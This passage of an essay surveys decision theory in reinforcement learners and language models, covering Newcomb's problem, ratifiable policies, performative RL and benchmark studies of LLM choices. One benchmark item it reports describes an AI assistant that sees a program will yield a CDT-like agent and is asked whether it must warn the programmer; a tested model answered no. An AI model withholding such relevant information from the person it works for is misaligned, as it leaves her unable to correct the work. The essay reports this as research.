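The estimator therefore lowers *p*, on average, wherever it starts. The true slope of *J* is +999,000. To see what is missing, write *r*₁(*p*) and *r*₂(*p*) for the average returns of one-boxing and two-boxing, and differentiate:

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \underbrace{r_1(p)-r_2(p)}_{-1{,}000} + \underbrace{p\,r_1'(p)+(1-p)\,r_2'(p)}_{1{,}000{,}000}$$

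The second part is the predictor's response, because raising *p* also makes a full box more likely. The standard estimator leaves it out.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this formula for problems with many states. Its gradient has the usual term and two more, one for how the policy changes the probabilities of moving between states and one for how it changes the rewards. Using it here would give the missing 1,000,000, but only if the learner knew or could estimate how the chance of a full box varies with *p*. The arrow to the prediction in FDT's graph supplies the same kind of information. A search over whole policies doesn't need this information, because it tries different policies and records what happens.

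### A predictor who copies the act

If the predictor also knows the seed, she knows in advance which action the agent will take, and she fills the box only if that action is one-boxing. One-boxing then always returns $1,000,000, and two-boxing always returns $1,000.

A learner that compares acts now learns to one-box. The standard policy-gradient estimator averages 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000, which is the true slope because *p* no longer affects the payoff once the act is given. Each policy's average return is the same as before, so a search over policies behaves the same with either predictor.

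| Learner | Predictor knows only *p* | Predictor copies the act |
|---|---|---|
| Compares acts, with up-to-date estimates | two boxes | one box |
| Standard policy gradient | two boxes | one box |
| Searches over whole policies | one box | one box |

The predictor needs to copy the act in only some rounds. If she has the seed in a fraction *k* of rounds and otherwise knows only *p*, one-boxing beats two-boxing by 1,000,000*k* − 1,000 dollars. A learner that compares acts will then move to one-boxing if the predictor has the seed in more than one round in a thousand.

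### Ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) is the founding work on reinforcement learners whose policy is predicted. Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In the paper's *Newcomblike decision process*, they can also depend directly on the learner's policy.

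In the motivating example, a driverless car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The reduction in accidents on careful days probably justifies the longer journeys. But once everyone knows that these cars are always careful, other drivers cut in front of them, which makes journeys even longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

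Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each act. Let *q*_π(*a* | *s*) be the expected future reward of act *a* in state *s* for a learner that follows the policy *π*. They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if it only ever takes acts that have the highest value given that policy:

$$\operatorname{supp}\,\pi(\cdot\mid s) \subseteq \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; q_\pi(a\mid s)$$

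Here "supp" means the set of acts that the policy takes with positive probability. The main theorem applies if the learner's probability of choosing the act with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and if its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. If the policy of such a learner converges, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting. If it were not, a better act would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would move towards that act. Common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, the learner never stops exploring, and its learning rates are suitable.

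In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows *p*, always taking two boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Always taking one box is the best policy, but given that policy, taking two boxes would pay $1,000 more. So none of these learners can converge to the best policy.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same act meets it, so the learner could settle on taking one box because it never finds out about the extra $1,000.

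Ratifiability doesn't always lead to a bad result. In Death in Damascus, suppose surviving is worth 10 in either city and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is then an even mix, which is also the best policy. A game can have several ratifiable policies. In one of the paper's examples, the learner plays against an opponent that draws its act from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, so the learner may settle on *b* and get 1 instead of 2, like the agent that pressed red twice.

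This theory does not cover a predictor that forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that such a predictor produces an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider their version, in which the predictor forecasts the policy, more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudorandomly, while someone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

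### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the act with the highest estimated value except in a small fraction of rounds, ε, when it tries something else. It never mixes evenly between two acts, so it can't converge in Death in Damascus.

A *softmax* learner mixes more smoothly, giving higher probability to acts with higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favors them. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of nothing. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Over at least 20,000 runs per cooling schedule, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

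They also constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three acts. Its only ratifiable policy is an even mix of the three, but a softmax learner near that mix tends to move away from it. They proved that such a learner almost surely never converges. They also simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The learners kept switching between acts, and the ε-greedy ones did so in longer and longer cycles. The researchers suspect that these learners can't converge either, but haven't proved it.

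An ε-greedy learner can also fail to settle in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it explores in 1% of rounds, keeps a running average of each act's payoff, and has mostly been taking one box. The opaque box is full 99% of the time, and the few rounds of two-boxing average $1,000 more, so the learner eventually switches to two-boxing. The opaque box is then nearly always empty, and repeated $1,000 payoffs lower the average for two-boxing. The learner now rarely updates its average for one-boxing, which stays near $990,000, so it soon switches back.

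This learner can take one box in the great majority of rounds without converging on one-boxing, which is consistent with the theorem. Its averages combine rounds it played under different policies, and across those rounds one-boxing is correlated with a full box. The learner compares acts, but with the kind of evidence that EDT uses.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an older experiment in which unmodified learners, including SARSA with 10% exploration, also maximised expected utility in Newcomb's problem and did the same in the prisoner's dilemma. The abstract suggests looking to causal decision theory for situations where this is undesirable.

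### Stable policies and optimal ones

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work, much of which has come from a field called performative reinforcement learning. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced the field in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for learners whose deployment changes their environment. For example, the loans a bank's lending rule approves can change the credit scores of later applicants.

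A *performatively stable* policy is the best response to the environment it creates. This property is close to ratifiability. A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest return once we count its effect on the environment. Mandal and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions and with an adjusted objective, repeatedly retraining on the changed environment leads to a stable policy.

The two can differ greatly in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a developer deploys a one-boxer and the predictor starts filling the box. The developer retrains the model on that environment, where two-boxing earns $1,001,000, and deploys a two-boxer. The predictor now leaves the box empty. Retraining again changes nothing, because two-boxing is also the best response to an empty box. The process has reached a stable policy that earns $1,000 a round.

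*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the earlier methods for pursuing stable but suboptimal policies, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Basu and colleagues have the same aim. They tested their gradient method on a small grid world, with 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations per run. It reached an average return of about 18, or 11 in a version that rewards randomness, while two methods designed for stability stayed near zero. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it allows a shortfall of the same order as the largest possible return.

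In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study a related problem, in which the environment can simulate the learner and respond to what it would have done. They argue that a learner has to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments, and propose measuring self-reflection by the learner's average performance across them.

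### Selection among fixed rules

Evolution can also search over policies, because selection depends on the total payoffs of agents that follow different rules. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses an evolutionary simulation to compare FDT with CDT. Each agent follows a fixed rule and does not learn, and the population changes as successful agents reproduce.

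The first simulation has 10,000 agents, divided equally among those that always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, those that always defect (standing in for CDT), and those that follow FDT. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. Before each game, each agent receives a signal that identifies its opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. With these numbers, FDT agents cooperate only if the signal indicates another FDT agent.

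Each generation has 100 rounds of random pairings. The program then copies 1% of the agents, removes 1% and gives 0.1% a random new type. High scorers are more likely to be copied, and low scorers to be removed. In the first generation, the expected payoff is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for the cooperators, and FDT agents later take over the population. FDT agents need a signal that is right about 65% of the time to win. At 60% or below, they always defect and do no better than CDT agents.

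In a second simulation, 3,000 agents faced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT again took over. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

These results illustrate the argument that FDT agents get into better situations, but much of the advantage comes from the simulation's design. In the prisoner's dilemma, the signal identifies the opponent's decision theory, and the simulation includes no type of agent that defects while being reliably mistaken for an FDT agent. FDT agents would cooperate with such an agent and lose to it.

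### An infra-Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent needs a probability for every model of the world it considers. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, also allows for cases where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities. The agent keeps a set of models and judges each policy by its worst result under any of them.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent of this kind in May 2026. It values a return *f* at

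$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}[f] = \inf_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)} \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b\big)$$

where *μ* is a probability distribution over possible histories, *λ* is its weight and *b* is an added constant. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected value to *b* instead of discarding it. If there is only one model, this constant doesn't affect the choice. If there are several, it can affect which one is the worst, so histories that the agent knows did not happen can still influence what it does. This makes the agent partly updateless.

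In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy *α* reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The average return is therefore

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\,] + (1-p)$$

which rises with *p* if *α* is above 0.55. The agent evaluates a list of possible values of *p* and picks the best. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it took one box above that threshold and two boxes below it, as it should.

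The agent learns nothing here, because the researchers give it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start. It also has no uncertainty about the model, so its worst-case return is just its expected return. It succeeds because it compares whole policies and takes into account that the prediction depends on them. Any other agent with that information and the same procedure would do equally well. The paper says that its agent outperforms classical decision theories on this problem, but it compares them only in words and acknowledges that EDT also takes one box.

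In a separate experiment, the researchers compare learners on two slot-machine arms, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. One Bayesian learner always takes the act with the highest expected value. Another uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and takes the act that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Regret is how much less a learner earns than someone who knows the true world.

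| Worlds that are risky | Learner | Its prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
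| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than Bayesian learners with badly wrong priors, but no better than a greedy one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gives it about 100 times the greedy learner's regret. Nobody predicts the learner in this experiment, so the paper doesn't show an infra-Bayesian agent learning to take one box.

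### What a designer has to specify

Calling a learning algorithm "causal" or "evidential" makes little sense without saying how the predictor works. A learner that compares acts ends up making CDT's choice if the predictor knows only the learner's probabilities, and the choice of EDT and FDT if the predictor copies the learner's act. The speed of learning matters too, as the ε-greedy learner shows.

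A search over whole policies is closest to UDT1.1, even when the learner can see inside the boxes. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the learner one-boxes with probability *p* on seeing box B full, and the predictor fills box B with probability *p*. A learner that compares acts after seeing box B full finds two-boxing $1,000 better. But if the learner takes the $1,000 whenever box B is empty, the average return of the whole policy is 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*²), which is highest when *p* is 1. The search therefore leads to one-boxing, even though the learner can see the extra $1,000.

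The source of the reward can matter as much as the algorithm. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, and finds that their behaviour depends on both their own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. For example, an overseer who sees only the act and uses CDT to score it will always rate two-boxing higher. The learner will then take two boxes even if the predictor copies its act. If the overseer instead opens the box and bases the score on the money, the overseer's decision theory doesn't affect what the agent does.

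A designer also has to decide whether the model keeps learning after deployment. Suppose training against a predictor who copies acts has brought *p* close to 1. If the model's parameters are then frozen, it will keep collecting nearly $1,000,000 a round from a predictor who knows only *p*. If it instead keeps learning from those rounds with the standard policy gradient, each update will on average push it towards taking both boxes.

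## What language models answer and do

Researchers can prove what behavior a simple reinforcement learner will converge to, but they can't do this for a large language model. Instead, they ask it questions, have it play games, or train it and see what changes. In the standard cases, most recent models reject the option CDT recommends, but it is much harder to tell which of the other theories describes them.

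### Questions with and without a right answer

In 2024, Oesterheld and four co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is informative about what a predictor or a similar agent does. Capability questions, such as which act EDT recommends in a given story, have an answer that every competent decision theorist accepts. Attitude questions ask what the model itself would do or advise. Decision theorists disagree about the answers to attitude questions, so a model could get every capability question right and still give the answer CDT recommends on every attitude question.

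One result from the 2024 work has lasted, although the models it tested are out of date. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, models that did well on the capability questions were more likely to take one box, as were models that did well on general tests of ability. Anthropic later found the same pattern when it evaluated its Claude Opus 4.7 model. Across all models run on DTBench, the current version of the questions, the correlation between capability and agreement with EDT is about 0.8. Among Anthropic's models alone, it is 0.97.

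DTBench has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, or all but about eight. Random guessing would score 40%, according to the research group Epoch AI. The best models now score so close to the maximum that the capability score can hardly explain any further change in their attitudes.

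Anthropic's newer models are also its more capable ones, and their agreement with EDT follows release date as closely as capability. A better understanding of decision theory could explain this trend, but so could anything else that changed steadily from one release to the next, including the amount of training text that discusses these puzzles.

Oesterheld and his co-authors tested a simpler explanation, that all models lean towards EDT to the same degree and the more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends. If so, a model's score on the capability questions about a story should account for its attitude to that story. General capability still helped to predict the attitude after they controlled for this score, so the simpler explanation is at best incomplete.

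Agreement with EDT on this benchmark is also weak evidence that a model favors EDT over FDT, because the two theories recommend the same answer to nearly every question. Emery Cooper, who checked all the questions, reviewed those on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not consistently give the EDT answer and found 17 that were clear tests of attitude. On 13 of these, EDT, FDT and an updateless version of EDT agree, so the model departed from all three. On only two does ordinary EDT differ from the updateless theories. Another depended on the question mentioning EDT by name, and the last was unclear.

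Cooper set aside another 16 questions because the answer could depend on something other than the model's decision theory. In one, a programmer asks an AI assistant whether a learning program will behave as desired. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs, which counts as a CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily say the same because the programmer didn't ask about decision theory.

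### Seven models and a smaller prize

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also describes an informal survey from early 2026, in which seven models gave their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem and to an unrelated probability puzzle, along with their confidence in each. All seven (Grok 4, Gemini 3, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) took one box. In large surveys, people split about evenly, with one-boxing slightly ahead, while professional philosophers choose two-boxing more often.

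The author then asked whether the answer would change if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still chose one box. Qwen declined to give a personal answer when the author asked it the questions again.

To see what the theories recommend here, let *M* be the large prize and *q* the predictor's accuracy. In the calculation that EDT and FDT share, one-boxing is worth *qM* and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + (1 − *q*)*M*. The two are equal when

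$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{500}{M}$$

For a prize of $1,000,000 this gives the familiar 50.05%. For $1,001 it gives 2001/2002, or about 99.95%. At $1,001, one-boxing is better only if the predictor is wrong less than once in about 2,000 predictions, and even against a perfect predictor it earns only $1 more than two-boxing.

DeepSeek assumed an accuracy of 99%, calculated that one box was worth $990.99 and two boxes $1,010.01, and chose two boxes with 95% confidence. Grok calculated the same figures but chose one box. The survey suggests that Grok may be the more principled of the two, because someone who switches was only following expected value. But EDT and FDT are both rules for following expected value, and at 99% accuracy both recommend two boxes, so by their standards DeepSeek was correct and Grok was mistaken. Claude answered that the logical structure hadn't changed and that one-boxing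 would still pay more with a reliable predictor, which is right if the predictor is nearly perfect. The follow-up question didn't specify an accuracy, so the answers partly reflect what each model assumed.

The survey ended with the smoking lesion problem. Every model that answered chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its choice. One-boxing and smoking together look like FDT, and some models named it. But the author accepts that a careful EDT agent that already knows its own craving also smokes, so these answers don't show whether a model is following FDT or EDT.

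The survey was exploratory. The author ran each question only a few times, asked later questions in the same conversation as earlier ones, and used two of the models through accounts that might have stored personal preferences. The models' stated confidence changed between attempts. The word "personal" may also have affected the answers, although asking "what do you think" gave consistent results. The survey is decent evidence that these models readily take one box in the textbook case, but weak evidence about why they do so.

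### Playing against a similar model

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, from August 2026, tests choices in games instead of opinions about puzzles. The researchers told each model to earn as many points as it could in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The prompt said that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that both had the same information. One comparison prompt did not mention similarity, and another mentioned a similarity score without giving a figure.

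An earlier version of the prompt described the model only as a certain percentage similar to its opponent. The researchers dropped this version because models interpreted the percentage differently. Some took it to mean similarity in values or style, some the chance that the two answers were correlated, and others the chance that both agents were drawing from the same distribution of answers.

With no mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Their responses to the percentage differed widely.

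| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | jumps from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | climbs from never to always over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | stays at zero throughout |
| GPT-4o | mixed at every level, rising slowly |

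The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate every time at between 60% and 80% similarity. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so a cooperation rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers also chose the models partly for their cost, and the strongest models of late 2026 are not among them.

The point at which a model should switch to cooperating depends on what it thinks a dissimilar opponent does. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice with probability *X* and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*X* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *X* is above 50%. If the opponent instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't match, the 75% threshold worked out earlier for these payoffs applies. In their written reasoning, the models usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second. Both thresholds are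 roughly consistent with the observed switches.

The researchers turned the first assumption into a general theory. In a *similarity equilibrium*, everyone follows the same strategy, and no player can gain by changing it if each other player would make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep the original strategy. If *b* is zero, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given what the others do. If *b* is one, the players are effectively exact copies and must choose the shared strategy that is best for all of them. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above one half.

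### Calculation or persuasion

At least two things could explain why the models cooperate. They may be treating the other agent's choice as correlated with their own and working out which act then leads to the best outcome. Or the word "similar" may simply make cooperation seem appropriate.

The best evidence for the first explanation comes from changing the payoffs. When the researchers multiplied every payoff by 3 or 10, the results hardly changed, as they should, since the threshold doesn't depend on scale. They then gave each player an extra 3 or 7 points whenever the other cooperated, which should lower the threshold from 50% to about 20% or 10%, respectively. With these bonuses, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost every time at between 10% and 30% similarity. We wouldn't expect a model that was only responding to a friendly word to adjust so closely to the payoffs.

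The models' written reasoning fits this too. Another language model checked each sample for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model, while concern for both players' total welfare was mostly absent. The argument that players who think alike will choose alike became more common as the stated similarity rose, eventually appearing in up to 96% of samples. GPT 5.4 mini, by contrast, tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, and so defected even at 100% similarity. But written reasoning isn't always what produces an answer, so this evidence is weaker than the payoff results.

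Other results support the second explanation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. With three players instead of two, cooperation became very hard to achieve, although the researchers' theory puts the threshold for their three-player game at 50% as well.

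One control varied the stated source of the similarity score. The researchers told the models that the score measured agreement on one of ten tests, which included moral dilemmas, personality questions and the Newcomb-like questions. Two of the tests were just random die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to high scores on those tests too. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that these scores were noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

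No decision theory discussed so far recommends this. An EDT agent cooperates if its choice is evidence about the opponent's choice, and an FDT agent cooperates if the opponent's act depends on the same decision function. Matching coin tosses don't establish either condition. So at least some of the models applied a sensible calculation to a number they had no reason to trust.

The researchers also had five models play using scores from real tests. They calculated one score from how often two models gave the same answers. For another, they showed a model the other's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked it to rate their similarity. An average payoff of 1 means everyone defected, and 2 means everyone cooperated.

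| Test behind the score | Payoff with scores from matching answers | Payoff with scores the models assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Very hard academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the academic questions, the models' answers differed so much that the first score led to almost no cooperation. But the same models rated each other as similar, and cooperated much more often because of those ratings. Mutual cooperation left both players better off, but it depended on a belief about similarity that their answers did not support. A model that had learned to exploit such beliefs could have defected and scored 3 points.

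The study's graded similarity scores in effect test imperfect twins, a case where the conditional and counterfactual versions of an updateless theory disagree. Cooperation at 70% similarity looks like the conditional version. However, a model could read "70% similar" as a 70% chance that the other agent runs exactly the same function, and with these payoffs the counterfactual version also cooperates when that chance is above one half. The prompt doesn't rule out this reading, so the results can't show which version a model is closer to.

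### Training a model towards CDT

If training can change these choices, a developer may be shaping a model's decision theory without intending to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 was trained on 32 short stories where it faces another instance of itself with the same parameters and prompt. In one story, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and nothing if both slash. If only one slashes, that seller gets 2 and the other loses 1.

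For each story, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Suppose *k* of the 16 cooperate. Then

- a cooperating answer scores (2*k* − 17)/15;
- a defecting answer scores 2*k*/15.

Defecting scores 17/15 more than cooperating, whatever *k* is. The training method strengthens answers that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it, so defection steadily becomes more common. The group's average score, *k*/16, falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation disappears. The same effect leads the standard policy gradient to two-boxing when the predictor knows only the learner's probabilities.

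The training also changed the model's stated opinions, although the stories never asked for its view of decision theory. In 1,000 samples, Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT and two moved the other way, a net shift of about a third of the EDT-only answers.

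The new opinion depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the model answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples both before and after training. In its reasoning about the second question, it reasoned its way to agreeing with most LessWrong users that cooperation is rational.

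The untrained model's reasoning suggests another explanation for cooperation in such tests. In the story about the fair, it went back and forth between the arguments for slashing and holding. It then noted that puzzles with an identical copy as the opponent are often designed to elicit cooperation, and chose to hold. A model that guesses what the puzzle's author wants may behave like an EDT or FDT agent on well-known puzzles and differently in other situations.

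The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They studied one model in an environment they had made as simple as they could, and they think a developer is very unlikely to train a commercial model on stories so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Similar but weaker pressure might arise wherever a developer trains many instances of a model to interact and rewards each one separately.

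A developer can remove this pressure by rewarding the total score of both players. In the stallholders' game, the total is 2 if both hold, 1 if one holds and 0 if neither does. Holding therefore adds one point to the total whatever the other seller does, so even a learner that compares single acts will learn to cooperate.

This experiment is in some tension with the trend on DTBench. If ordinary reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT, including in their stated views, why do more capable models keep moving away from it? One of the benchmark's developers suggests in the comments on the post that companies don't yet do much training of the relevant kind. Another commenter says models may behave more like CDT agents than their stated views would indicate. A benchmark that recorded decisions instead of opinions could help settle this.

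A developer could also train a decision attitude on purpose. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this for risk aversion in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, though risk aversion is a different attitude from those in Newcomb-like problems. They wrote a short first-person description of an agent that would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but would still take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. One copy of a model answered with this description in its prompt, and they trained a second copy to give similar answers without it. The training situations were open-ended and never listed options with numerical probabilities.

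Dhoot and colleagues then tested whether the attitude carried over to new formats, such as choosing through a software tool or making a decision partway through a longer task. On two Qwen models, the best trained versions chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on menus of gambles. On two Gemma models, the versions trained on menus did as well or better. On the Gemma models, the attitude also carried over from money to computing time and, less strongly, to saving lives.

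The same training slightly changed the models' answers about decision theory, although they had not been trained on Newcomb-like problems. Agreement with EDT on DTBench fell somewhat for all four models, and agreement with CDT rose for three. Dhoot and colleagues think a small shift of this kind suits a risk-averse agent. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the choices of many copies facing independent gambles can expect a fairly predictable combined result, so it has less reason to avoid each gamble.

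### Cases that would separate the theories

When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they prefer, each named FDT in all 100 samples. The models' answers to Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma can't confirm this stated preference, because EDT, FDT and UDT recommend the same acts in both problems.

Counterfactual mugging, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker would separate EDT from FDT and UDT, because an EDT agent updates on its observations before it acts. DTBench has a few questions of this kind, but they ask only for an opinion. The seven-model survey suggests trying Parfit's hitchhiker next.

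These cases are unusually easy to stage with a language model because the experimenter can actually predict what the model will do, as a comment on the Kimi experiment notes for Parfit's hitchhiker. For counterfactual mugging, an experimenter could run the prompt for the losing side 1,000 times with fresh seeds and record how often the model pays. If it pays in 80% of those runs, the experimenter would award the prize in 80% of the runs on the winning side. The prompt would have to explain this procedure and say whose points count. It would also need an unfamiliar story, like that of the stallholders, so that the model couldn't recognise the puzzle and repeat an answer from its training text.

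Even a model that paid might be following FDT, UDT1.0 or UDT1.1. To distinguish action selection from policy selection, an experimenter has to give copies of the model different inputs. The similarity study used only symmetric games, and the Kimi experiment gave both copies the same prompt. Dai's game would give one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, but a model could win it by habitually matching 1 with A and 2 with B.

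The game with red and green buttons would be a better test. Two instances would each learn whether they were on the first or second try, and would share the same payoffs as before. The experimenter would show both instances a record in which earlier copies had nearly always pressed red. If a UDT1.0 agent took the record as a guide to what the other instance would do, it would press red. A UDT1.1 agent would compare complete policies and press green on both tries.
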